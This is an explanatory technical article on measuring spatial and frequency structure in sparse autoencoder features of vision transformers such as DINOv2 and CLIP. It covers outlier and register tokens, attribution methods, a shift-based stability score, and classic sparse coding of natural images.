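# Spatial and Frequency Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features of Images, and How to Measure It

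## What is a sparse autoencoder feature of an image model, and what could its structure mean?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation, a list of several hundred numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of thousands. A feature is one of these directions, together with a number giving its strength. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one visual concept, such as fur, a staircase or the outline of a wing. Single neurons rarely do, because most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A feature that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

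SAEs became popular for studying language models, and researchers then applied them to image models. In an image model, a feature activates at particular locations in the picture. It may cover a whole object or only parts of it, and it may depend on fine texture or broad shape. This structure matters for interpreting the feature, because a feature that activates all over dogs could detect either dogs or fur.

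### From pixels to patch tokens

Most of the evidence comes from vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, classifies images well when it treats an image as a sequence of small square patches. The network turns the pixels of each patch into a vector with one matrix multiplication, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each patch's vector is called a patch token. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer a patch token may depend on pixels anywhere in the image.

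DINOv2, for example, is a model family that Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained on images without labels in *DINOv2*. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, so an image 224 pixels square gives a grid of 16 by 16. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, *facebook dinov2 base imagenet1k 1 layer*, lists the output as 256 patch tokens, one class token and four optional register tokens, or 261 tokens with registers. In the base-size model, each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

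The class token doesn't correspond to any patch and serves as a summary of the whole image. Registers are extra tokens added to fix a problem that Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had roughly ten times the usual length, mostly in plain background. These tokens had lost much of their local content. A linear probe recovered a patch's position from them 23% of the time, against 42% for ordinary patch tokens. Yet on an aircraft-recognition dataset, a classifier given just one of them was right 79% of the time, against 17% for an ordinary one. The model was apparently using background patches to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues added spare tokens for that purpose, the outliers disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts,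 but they used four.

This matters when reading a spatial map, because without registers a patch of empty sky may hold information about the aeroplane. CLIP, the other model that SAE studies often use, was trained to match images to text. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) shows the same outliers in several versions of CLIP.

### How an SAE rewrites a token

Let $x$ be one token's activation, with $d$ entries. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply to patch tokens, the SAE computes

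$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b,$$

and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z).$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ scores every feature against the token, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the scores to zero. The result is the sparse code $z$, with one entry per feature. The decoder adds the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each column is called an atom, and together the columns form the dictionary. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. In the loss, the first term is the reconstruction error, and $S(z)$ penalizes codes that are not sparse.

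Older sparse coding methods solved a separate optimization problem for every activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as a learned shortcut that replaces this search with a single forward pass but may not find the best code.

Three ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the image studies:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative scores to zero and adds the sum of the remaining activations, times $\lambda$, to the loss.
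- TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries of each token's code and zeroes the rest, with no penalty term.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ tokens, so $k$ is only an average.

The choice of sparsity method affects the codes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that the L1 penalty pushes every positive activation toward zero, so it distorts strengths as well as removing weak features. TopK avoids that but uses as many features for a blank wall as for a crowded street. BatchTopK lets the number vary. In language models, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) found that some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80.

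*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2-base with registers, using 1.4 million images and $k = 8$. The SAE reproduced more than 88% of the activation variance ($R^2$). With an average of eight features active per token, the average feature fires on one token in 4,000, or about once every fifteen images.

The loss is computed separately for each token, so shuffling an image's patch tokens would not change it. Any spatial order in the features must therefore come from the activations. SAEs trained on the class token, as in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), give one code per image and no spatial map. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to find the patch-token features that support a given class-token feature.

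### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual justification for SAEs is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions, $x \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the atoms. Fel and colleagues and Mencattini and colleagues both state it with three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: there are far more atoms than dimensions, $c \gg d$.
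- Quasi-orthogonality: atoms have length one, and no two of them overlap by more than a small amount, $\max_{i \neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \leq \varepsilon$.
- Sparsity: at most $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, with $k \ll c$.

The conditions depend on one another. A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so 32,000 atoms must overlap somewhat. This overlap does little harm as long as few atoms are active together.

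In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue that the three conditions are at most necessary for human-interpretable concepts, because an SAE can satisfy all of them and still learn directions that people can't interpret. Mencattini and colleagues add that the linear representation hypothesis describes one activation at a time and doesn't specify how neighbouring patches should relate.

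The quasi-orthogonality condition also fits real dictionaries poorly. Fel and colleagues found that their atoms overlapped more than random directions do, and that some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as an atom for white shirts and one for black shirts. The condition limits the overlap between every pair, so one such pair violates it. But these findings describe only the dictionary that one SAE learned, and DINOv2 itself could be organized differently.

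### Four things one can measure

"The feature" can refer to any of four objects, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the others.

The atom is a fixed direction, the same for every image. When researchers compare two training runs, they usually compare atoms.

A feature's activation map for one image is the feature's strength at each patch, laid out on the 16 by 16 grid. Averaging these maps over many images, position by position, gives the feature's footprint, which shows whether the feature is stronger at some positions, such as the left edge.

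A feature also has a set of images that activate it. Researchers commonly look at the few that activate it most strongly and name the feature after what those images have in common. The name therefore depends on which images they search. Stevens and colleagues looked in DINOv2 for a counterpart to a "Brazil" feature they had found in CLIP. One candidate fired on Brazilian imagery, but its strongest images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, were of lamps.

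Finally, a feature has inputs that drive it, meaning the pixels that would change its activation if altered. Attention moves information across the image, so these pixels can be far from where the feature fires. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP feature labeled "Despair" that activates most strongly on a patch of background floor. The paper's attribution method traces this activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

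A pattern in any of these objects can have more than one cause. For example, some features in Fel and colleagues' dictionary fire only at the left or the bottom of the frame. The model may still carry its position code, the training photographs may tend to show certain things in certain places (such as grass at the bottom), or the features may respond to simple local geometry. Fel and colleagues do not rule out any of these explanations.

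### Three meanings of "frequency"

Image frequency is how fast brightness varies across the picture, in cycles per image. A 224-pixel-wide image can hold at most 112 cycles, with light and dark pixels alternating. Map frequency is how fast a feature's activation varies from patch to patch. Researchers measure it with the graph Laplacian of the patch grid, a matrix that captures differences between neighbouring patches. A 16-patch row can hold at most 8 cycles. Firing rate is the share of patches or images on which the feature is active, and the SAE literature often calls this "frequency" too. In a single paper, Fel and colleagues use "frequency-based cues" to refer to texture in the image and "frequency–energy trade-off" to refer to how often features fire.

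Suppose a feature detects fine fur, and a large dog fills a block of 10 by 8 patches. If the hairs repeat every 4 pixels, the feature responds to an image frequency of 56 cycles per image. If the photograph is blurred enough to erase the hairs, the feature stops activating, even though the dog's outline is still visible.

The feature is on across the dog and off elsewhere, so its map looks nothing like the fur. Activation differs within only 36 of the grid's 480 pairs of adjacent patches, all on the dog's border. If the same 80 active patches were scattered singly over the image, it would differ within 320 pairs. The map frequency is therefore low, while the image frequency is high. Firing rate is separate from both. If one image in 200 shows such a dog, the feature fires on 0.5% of images and about 0.16% of patches.

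Somebody who saw only the map would probably label this feature "dog". Ro and colleagues use the same case to argue that a label cannot show whether a feature depends on evidence from the whole animal or responds to a local texture. A feature for soft shading that switches on at a few isolated patches would have the opposite combination, with low image frequency and high map frequency.

### Three meanings of "stable"

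Seed stability is agreement between two separately trained SAEs at the end of training, which researchers score by pairing up similar atoms. Stabilization means that runs with different starting points converge during training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) stress this difference in *Ablating Archetypes* because two runs that begin with the same dictionary already agree before training, so their agreement at the end is not evidence that the data made them converge.

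Shift stability is how little a feature's activation map changes when the image is cropped slightly differently. Ro and colleagues measure it by taking two crops of one picture, offset by one patch in each direction. On a 16 by 16 grid, the crops share 225 patches with identical pixels, and only the position codes and a strip of surroundings differ. They compare the two maps over the shared area using the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to rearrange one map into the other. Seed stability instead measures how consistently retraining recovers a feature's atom, so a feature could appear in every training run and its activation could still jump across the picture when the crop moves by 14 pixels.

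### Criteria for a meaningful concept

Researchers have proposed several criteria for deciding that a feature is a real concept and not a by-product of training:

- People can name it. Chiaburu and colleagues automate this check. One language model reads captions of image patches alongside the feature's activations and guesses the concept; the same model or another then uses that guess to predict activations on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.
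- It recurs across runs. An atom that reappears from different random seeds is less likely to be an accident of one run, according to the reasoning that Brzozowski and Chung describe. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies the idea to language models, comparing how well automatic explanations fit the features that recur and those that do not.
- It covers a coherent region. For Mencattini and colleagues, a feature that is supposed to detect an object but leaves holes inside it is harder to interpret and harder to trust.
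- It responds to the right change in the image. Fel and colleagues filtered pictures to remove soft shadows, or to keep only fine detail, and recorded how features useful for judging depth reacted. Han and colleagues start from a blank image and put patches back one at a time, to see which of them revive the feature.
- The model uses it. Stevens and colleagues encode a token, change one feature's value, decode the result, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They then check whether the output changes as the feature's name predicts, for example whether suppressing "sand" removes sand from a segmentation and leaves the rest of the scene alone.

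## Where in an image do features fire, and what do they depend on?

Researchers usually inspect a feature by overlaying its activation map on the image as a heatmap. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built an SAE called PatchSAE to do this for CLIP. They trained it on the output of the 11th of 12 layers in CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. PatchSAE has 49,152 features and encodes each patch token and the class token separately.

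Lim and colleagues map where a feature fires by multiplying each patch of the image by the feature's activation there. This acts as a soft mask, turning patches black where the feature is off and leaving the rest visible. In two pictures of hens with different styles and backgrounds, one feature picked out the bird both times, while features for "yellow" and "net" did not appear in both.

They also turn each map into a single number for the image, by counting the tokens on which the feature is active:

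$$a_i[s] = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big).$$

Here $h_{i,j}[s]$ is the strength of feature $s$ at token $j$ of image $i$, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. Adding the counts over all images of a class gives a ranking of the features for that class. To test the ranking, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction and had CLIP classify ImageNet images by comparing them with text descriptions. Accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82% with all features on, and to 0.1% with all off. Switching off the top-ranked features of each class cut accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random features made little difference until the number grew large.

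So the highly ranked features do matter to the model, but the count favours features that fire on many patches. A feature that fires on 100 background patches scores 100, while one that fires on the three patches of a beak scores three. A heatmap also shows only where the feature fired. Lim and colleagues describe the highlighted patches as the ones that contribute to the concept, which is true only if the feature depends on the patches it fires on. It often does, but there are important exceptions.

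### Features tied to a position in the frame

It takes heatmaps from many images to show whether a feature tends to fire in a certain part of the frame. Fel and colleagues looked for such tendencies in their 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2-base. They used an archetypal SAE, in which each atom must be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 128,000 cluster centres). They chose it to make dictionaries more reproducible, a benefit that later work disputes. They trained it on all 261 tokens, so the class token and the four registers have features too.

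For each feature $i$, Fel and colleagues compute the entropy of its footprint $\omega_i$, which measures how evenly the feature's average activation over $N$ images is spread across the token positions $t$:

$$\omega_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_{n,t,i}, \qquad p_i(t) = \frac{\omega_i(t)}{\sum_{t'}\omega_i(t')}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_t p_i(t)\ln p_i(t).$$

If a feature fires equally on all 261 tokens, every $p_i(t)$ is 1/261 and the entropy is $\ln 261 \approx 5.56$, the highest possible value. If it fires equally on 16 tokens, such as the leftmost column of patches, the entropy is $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. If it fires equally on only the four registers, the entropy is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and if it fires on only one token position, the entropy is zero.

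Because the scale is logarithmic, entropy detects mild positional preferences poorly. A feature that fires only in the left half of the image can still score $\ln 128 \approx 4.85$, not far below the maximum. Entropy also ignores arrangement, so a feature that fires on 16 scattered patches can score the same as one that fires on a single column of 16. Very rare features score low because they have so few activations. One that fired only ten times in the data set can't exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, wherever it fired. This is a minor problem for the average feature here, which fires about 91,000 times in 1.4 million images.

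Most features had high entropy, but a high-entropy feature can still fire on only a small part of each image. A feature for dogs' noses may fire on two patches per photograph and still have a nearly flat footprint, because noses appear all over the frame across photographs.

The low-entropy features include those that fire only at the left or the bottom of the frame. Three more positional features indicate that a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. They fire weakly across the whole data set, whereas most features fire rarely. In the later conference version of the paper, Fel and colleagues take these dense but weak features as a sign that the activations are not purely sparse.

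Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recover a token's position from its activation at each layer. The classifiers recovered the exact grid cell up to layer 8, but their accuracy collapsed after that. The subspace that carries position also shrank, from many dimensions in the early layers to about two at the end. Two dimensions are enough for one horizontal and one vertical coordinate, which fits the coarse left, right and bottom features.

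The main alternative explanation is that photographs tend to show certain things in certain places. This could explain the bottom features, since the bottom of a photograph often shows ground or grass, but few things typically appear on one particular side. The left and right features therefore probably come from the position code. *What DINO saw* (2026) suggests a possible test. DINOv2 learned its position codes, while its successor DINOv3 uses rotary encoding, which introduces position through the attention computation, apparently to keep it out of the features. If an SAE trained on DINOv3 still had strong left and right features, leftover position codes would be a less convincing explanation.

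Other low-entropy features are specific to tokens that don't correspond to any location in the image. Exactly one feature fires only on the class token, and it fires in every image. Fel and colleagues compare it to a passport because it seems to mark the token's identity and is closely related to the token's position code. The SAE must therefore represent everything else in the class token with features that other tokens also use.

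Registers have hundreds of features of their own. The examples that Fel and colleagues show respond to lighting, motion blur, rippling reflections, artistic style and wide-angle distortion. These are properties of the whole photograph, so it makes sense that the model doesn't store them at any one patch. The evidence is a selection of examples, not a count of how many register features fit this description.

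### Features that follow an object's outline, or avoid it

A footprint shows where a feature fires relative to the image frame. Many features instead fire at a consistent position relative to an object, and averaging over images hides this pattern.

Some features fire along the borders of objects. To find the features that matter for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, Fel and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINOv2's activations. They ranked each feature by its average activation, weighted by how strongly its atom pushes the probe's output. All of the top 50 fired in narrow bands along edges, such as those of limbs, ears, domes, rooflines and the spines of a sea urchin. Their atoms were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were.

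The conference version's abstract overstates the result when it claims that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The fifty top-ranked features are 0.16% of the dictionary, and their ranking doesn't show that the others are useless. The probe also needs information that identifies the region inside the outline as a cat.

In classification, one of the three most important features for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, fired around the animal but not on it. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. From the heatmap alone, such a feature looks like a background detector, and a reader might conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by the grass around them.

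To check this, Fel and colleagues used RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the feature responds. The importance of location $i$ is the feature's average activation over all the random masks $m$ that leave $i$ visible:

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}_m\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

where $f(x \odot m)$ is the feature's activation on the masked image. Each explanation took 8,000 passes through the model. The most important region was consistently the animal. When the animal disappeared, so did the feature, even though the grass where it had been firing was still there.

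Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation: the object exists, but not at this token. They suggest this might be useful because the classifier takes as input the average of all patch tokens together with the class token. Evidence stored in the background therefore counts as much as evidence stored on the animal, and it remains available if something partly covers the animal. The conference version presents the negation interpretation more cautiously and allows that attention may simply have spread evidence about the rabbit over the rest of the image.

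The masking test can't distinguish between these two readings, because both predict that the feature depends on the rabbit. The feature is off precisely where the animal is, which favours the negation reading, but this could also happen if the SAE had other, more specific features for the animal's own patches. Under either reading, the region where a feature fires can be completely separate from the region it depends on, so a heatmap of the first may not show the second. An Elsewhere feature would also rank very high by number of active patches, the kind of ranking PatchSAE uses, because it fires on most of the picture.

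### Tracing an activation back to its causes

Other work found features because they were important for classification. Han and colleagues wanted to know how common such mismatches are. They trained an SAE on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, using 500 million image patches per layer. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, estimates how much each input patch contributed to a given activation. They call the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field.

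The estimate comes from AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. It treats the feature's activation as the total relevance and propagates it backwards through the SAE encoder and then the transformer. At each step it divides the relevance among the inputs according to their contributions, until all of it has reached the image patches. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas RISE needs thousands of passes.

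The method can reveal dependencies that a heatmap doesn't show. The "Despair" feature's activation on a patch of floor traces back to spilled pills, and Han and colleagues report that the feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. Another feature needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, so "roaring face" is a better name for it than "open mouth", which its heatmap suggests.

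To check the attributions, they ran the blank-image test described earlier, putting patches back in order of attributed importance. Across layers, the feature's activation recovered faster this way than when they put back the patches where the feature had been most active. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods (integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and plain gradients). The attributions gave a small improvement even for features that fire where their evidence is.

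A mostly blank image is unlike CLIP's training images, so the recovery curves may not describe normal behaviour very precisely. Ranking patches by activation is bound to do badly when a feature fires on different patches from the ones that cause it to fire, so the comparison with other attribution methods is more informative than the comparison with this baseline.

Han and colleagues then checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand, and flagged as non-local those whose strongest patches didn't match their receptive field. They found few before layer 9, all of them features of the class token. The number rose in the later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% were non-local. These tended to be abstract, such as "knight in armour" or "three". The trend makes sense, since each layer of attention can bring a token more information from other tokens.

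The 14% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 100 features, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 9% to 22%, and Han and colleagues say the manual judgement is subjective. The first 100 features are also probably not typical. The SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of features has to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This pushes general features to the front, and they may be non-local more or less often than the thousands of specific features that follow.

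### Scoring how far a map moves

A score that needs no human judge would solve part of this problem. Ro and colleagues proposed one in April 2026, the Contextual Dependency Score. It uses the shifted crops described earlier: if a feature responds to what is in a patch, it should stay on that patch when the frame moves slightly. For CLIP-B/16, with its 14 by 14 grid, Ro and colleagues compute the score as follows:

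1. Find the five ImageNet validation images that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Resize each image to 15 by 15 patches, and cut out two 14 by 14 crops, one from the top left corner and one from the bottom right.
3. Run both crops through the model and the SAE, and keep the feature's activations on the 13 by 13 patches that the crops share.
4. Divide each map by its sum, so that it adds up to one, and compute the earth mover's distance between the two maps, measured in patches.
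5. Divide the distance by the diagonal of the shared grid, $13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4$, so that models with different grids are comparable, and average over the five images.

In a formula, with $M_1$ and $M_2$ standing for the two normalized maps, $p$ for the width of the grid and $s$ for the shift (here one patch), this is

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \frac{\text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big)}{(p-s)\sqrt{2}}.$$

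Suppose a feature fires on a single patch in the first crop, and in the second crop it fires five patches to the right of the same content. The earth mover's distance is 5, and the score is $5/18.4 \approx 0.27$. The score would be the same if half the activation stayed in place and the other half moved ten patches. A feature that stays on its content scores 0, and one that drifts by one patch scores 0.05.

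Ro and colleagues applied this to SAEs trained on the last layer of three CLIP models. In each model, most features formed a large peak at low scores, with smaller, separate peaks higher up. They placed a threshold in the gap, at 0.14 for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 for CLIP-L/14 and 0.13 for the 336-pixel version of CLIP-L/14. These thresholds correspond to average movements of about 2.6, 4.2 and 4.2 patches. Features above the threshold made up 29%, 15% and 32% of the three dictionaries. The base-size versions of DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3 also showed a main peak and a separate high-scoring region.

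The high-scoring features mostly fire on outlier tokens, the patch tokens with unusually large norms that Darcet and colleagues discovered. In CLIP-B/16, these features had an average activation of 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on other patches. Low-scoring features showed the opposite pattern, averaging 10.39 on outliers and 31.51 on other patches. The outliers also change position when the crop moves. In DINOv2, the class token's attention to outliers shifted by an earth mover's distance of 6.96, compared with 0.61 for ordinary patches.

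Averaging may explain part of that difference. Attention to ordinary patches is spread over a large area, so small changes tend to cancel out, while two or three outliers are too few for this to happen. Similarly, a feature that fires on a single patch will tend to score higher than one that covers half the image, even if both are equally unreliable. Comparing each feature with others that fire on the same number of patches would show how much this matters.

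### What happens when the features are removed

Ro and colleagues call low-scoring features local and high-scoring ones global. To support this, they subtracted one group's contribution from every patch token and trained linear probes on what was left for classification on ImageNet, segmentation on ADE20K and depth estimation on NYUd, a set of indoor scenes.

| Model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K overlap (mIoU, %) | NYUd depth error (lower is better) |
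|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | none | 74.82 | 25.87 | 0.8841 |
| | high-scoring | 75.54 | 26.02 | 0.8616 |
| | low-scoring | 64.86 | 11.65 | 0.9481 |
| CLIP-L/14 | none | 80.82 | 26.66 | 0.8029 |
| | high-scoring | 81.28 | 26.44 | 0.7994 |
| | low-scoring | 78.30 | 13.89 | 0.8878 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336 px | none | 80.69 | 24.89 | 0.8063 |
| | high-scoring | 82.11 | 24.00 | 0.7894 |
| | low-scoring | 82.89 | 15.48 | 0.8825 |

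Removing the low-scoring features cut the segmentation score by about half or more in CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14, and by more than a third in the 336-pixel model. It also worsened depth estimates in every model. Removing the high-scoring features hardly affected segmentation and slightly improved depth estimates. Results were similar for DINOv2, where the segmentation score fell from 25.26 to 15.47 without the low-scoring features and rose to 26.11 without the high-scoring ones.

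This is weaker evidence for the local and global labels than it appears. Segmentation requires a label for every patch, and the high-scoring features are concentrated on a few outlier patches, so removing those features could not have hurt segmentation much. The low-scoring group is also much larger, nearly six times as large in CLIP-L/14, so removing random groups of the same sizes would have been a useful control. In the depth task, the probe also received the unmodified class token alongside every patch, so it still had global information after the high-scoring features were removed.

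The classification results are mixed. Removing the high-scoring features raised accuracy in all three models, which suggests that these features interfere with linear classification. But the 336-pixel model reached its highest accuracy, 82.89%, when the low-scoring features were removed instead. In DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, removing low-scoring features also reduced accuracy less in larger models. Ro and colleagues conclude that high-scoring features may become more useful for classification as model size or resolution increases. They don't explain why removing either group helps the 336-pixel model.

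### Is a feature that jumps around broken?

It is reasonable to call a feature unreliable if it moves halfway across the image when the frame shifts by 16 pixels, unless the model is using the patch where the feature fires to store information about the whole image. That information does not need to be stored in the same patch every time.

The best evidence for the storage explanation is an experiment that moves the outliers. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. They found that fewer than ten neurons in layer 6 were strongly active wherever an outlier was about to form. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the outlier appeared at that patch, and they could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

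Moving the outliers out of the image and into an extra blank token left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy unchanged, at 71.3% for the base model and 76.4% for the large one. Setting the neurons that produce the outliers to zero, without moving the outliers elsewhere, lowered the base model's accuracy by about 20%. So the model depends on the outliers but not on their location. In DINOv2-large, a linear classifier given only an outlier token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, close to the 85.6% for the class token and well above the 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image.

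This makes it hard to treat an unstable location as a defect in itself. However, Jiang and colleagues studied tokens and neurons, not SAE features. An outlier token can carry useful information even if some of the SAE features that describe it are junk. Ro and colleagues' examples are consistent with this, since some high-scoring features fire on clearly related images and others on images with little in common.

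Total strength could distinguish features that carry information about the whole image from noisy ones. When the crop shifts, the first kind should keep roughly the same total strength, even if the feature moves to another patch, whereas a noisy feature should change in strength as well. The Contextual Dependency Score discards this information because it divides each map by its sum before comparing them. The division is also undefined if the feature vanishes completely from one crop. Reporting the change in total strength next to the distance would take no extra work.

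Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree that outlier tokens hold global content. They trained separate SAEs on register tokens and on outlier tokens from layer 8 of DINOv2-small. Register features mostly represented objects and other high-level concepts, while outlier features represented texture and background. Switching off an image's five most active register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. They conclude that outlier tokens are a "texture sink", where the model stores information about surfaces and structure.

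Switching off the five least active register features reduced similarity by 47.05%, almost as much as switching off the five most active, so the damage has little to do with what the features mean. Varma and colleagues found that averaging out one register did almost nothing, while averaging out a second caused a drop of about 0.50. They conclude that the intervention breaks the register system as a whole.

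The labels are doubtful too. Gemma 3, a vision-language model, wrote them by describing the image patches where each feature was most active. Outliers tend to sit on plain background, so Gemma 3 will mention background whatever the token stores. Relying on these labels would be the same mistake as taking an Elsewhere feature for a grass detector. Varma and colleagues checked the labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's representation and report good agreement, but they give no score.

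They may also not have studied the same phenomenon. They defined outliers as the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, which labels some tokens as outliers in every model, even if none are extreme. Darcet and colleagues reported extreme tokens in a large DINOv2 model. The texture-sink idea could still be right for small models or middle layers, but it does little to weaken the evidence from Jiang and colleagues.

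A low Contextual Dependency Score can also mislead. A feature might fire only in the third column of patches from the left of the frame. When the crop shifts by one patch, the feature moves by one patch relative to the content, which gives a score of about 0.05 in CLIP-B/16. It would count as local, although it doesn't depend on the content of any patch. An Elsewhere feature that covers the whole background in both crops would also score low, although it depends entirely on the animal. The score measures whether a feature stays in place, and Ro and colleagues treat that as a measure of how wide an area the feature depends on. Measuring this dependence directly would require attribution maps like those of Han and colleagues, from which one could compute the distance between where a feature fires and the patches it depends on.

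Models with registers can be used to test whether the storage explanation holds for SAE features. Darcet and colleagues found that a register takes over the outliers' role, while ordinary patches keep about the same local information. If high-scoring features mostly represent global information stored on some patch, the high-scoring group should shrink or disappear in a DINOv2 trained with registers, and similar features should appear on the registers instead. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that fire only on registers, which fits this prediction. If the high-scoring group stayed just as large, the SAE would more likely be the cause.

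## Which spatial frequencies and orientations do features respond to?

An attribution map shows which patches a feature depends on, but not what it responds to in them, such as fine texture, an edge at a particular angle or a broad change in brightness. Neuroscientists measure the tuning of visual neurons by showing an animal simple patterns with different orientations and frequencies and recording how strongly each neuron responds. The same method works for SAE features, although researchers have used it much more for orientation than for frequency.

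### Sparse codes of natural images

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code directly on the pixels of small patches cut from natural photographs. Perrinet (2015), in *Sparse models for Computer Vision*, describes their method as a search for a dictionary $\Phi$ and coefficients $a$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}\lVert I - \Phi a\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_i \log\Big(1 + \frac{a_i^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

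Here $I$ is the patch as a list of pixel values, and $\sigma_n$ is the noise level. The two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty, as in an SAE's loss. The algorithm alternates between finding good coefficients for each patch, with the dictionary fixed, and changing the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error.

The learned atoms looked like short edges and stripes. Each was localized in the patch, oriented at a particular angle, and band-pass (it responded to a limited range of frequencies). Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), have the same three properties. The cost function has no term for edges, so sparsity and the statistics of photographs were enough to produce them.

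### How to measure a filter

To describe such a filter, researchers fit a Gabor function to it, which is a striped pattern that fades out with distance from its centre:

$$g(x,y) = A\exp\Big(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x' + \phi).$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ are measured from the filter's centre and rotated by its angle $\theta$. The fit gives the filter's position, orientation $\theta$, frequency $f$ and phase $\phi$. A phase of 0 puts a bright stripe at the centre, and a phase of 90 degrees puts an edge there.

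Bandwidth describes how wide a range of frequencies the filter responds to. As the frequency of a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) changes, the filter's response follows a bell curve centred near $f$. It drops to half its height at about $f \pm 0.187/\sigma_x$. Researchers usually give the distance between these two points in octaves, where one octave is a doubling:

$$b = \log_2\frac{f_{\text{high}}}{f_{\text{low}}}.$$

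A filter with half-height points at 2.8 and 5.7 cycles per image has a bandwidth of $\log_2(5.7/2.8) \approx 1.03$ octaves and a peak near 4.25 cycles per image. Its $\sigma_x$ is about 0.13 image widths, so only about 1.3 cycles fit between the points where its envelope falls to half strength. Doubling $\sigma_x$ at the same peak frequency would double the number of cycles and cut the bandwidth to about half an octave. A filter with half-height points at 28 and 57 cycles per image has the same bandwidth as the original because it is the same pattern at a tenth of the size.

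### The mismatch with monkey neurons

In 2002, Dario Ringach compared Gabor fits for sparse-coding filters with fits for neurons in macaque V1. *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1* (Huml, Tasissa and Ba, 2023) summarizes the discrepancy: sparse coding produces too many sharply tuned filters with several long stripes and too few broadly tuned ones that look like blobs.

Later models tried to correct this. Rehn and Sommer (2007) limited the number of active units instead of their average activity, which produced more varied shapes. Zylberberg and colleagues (2011) used a network of spiking neurons that learn only from information available at their own synapses. Yerxa and Simoncelli (2022) dropped reconstruction and trained the units so that neighbouring patches of an image had similar, low-dimensional codes.

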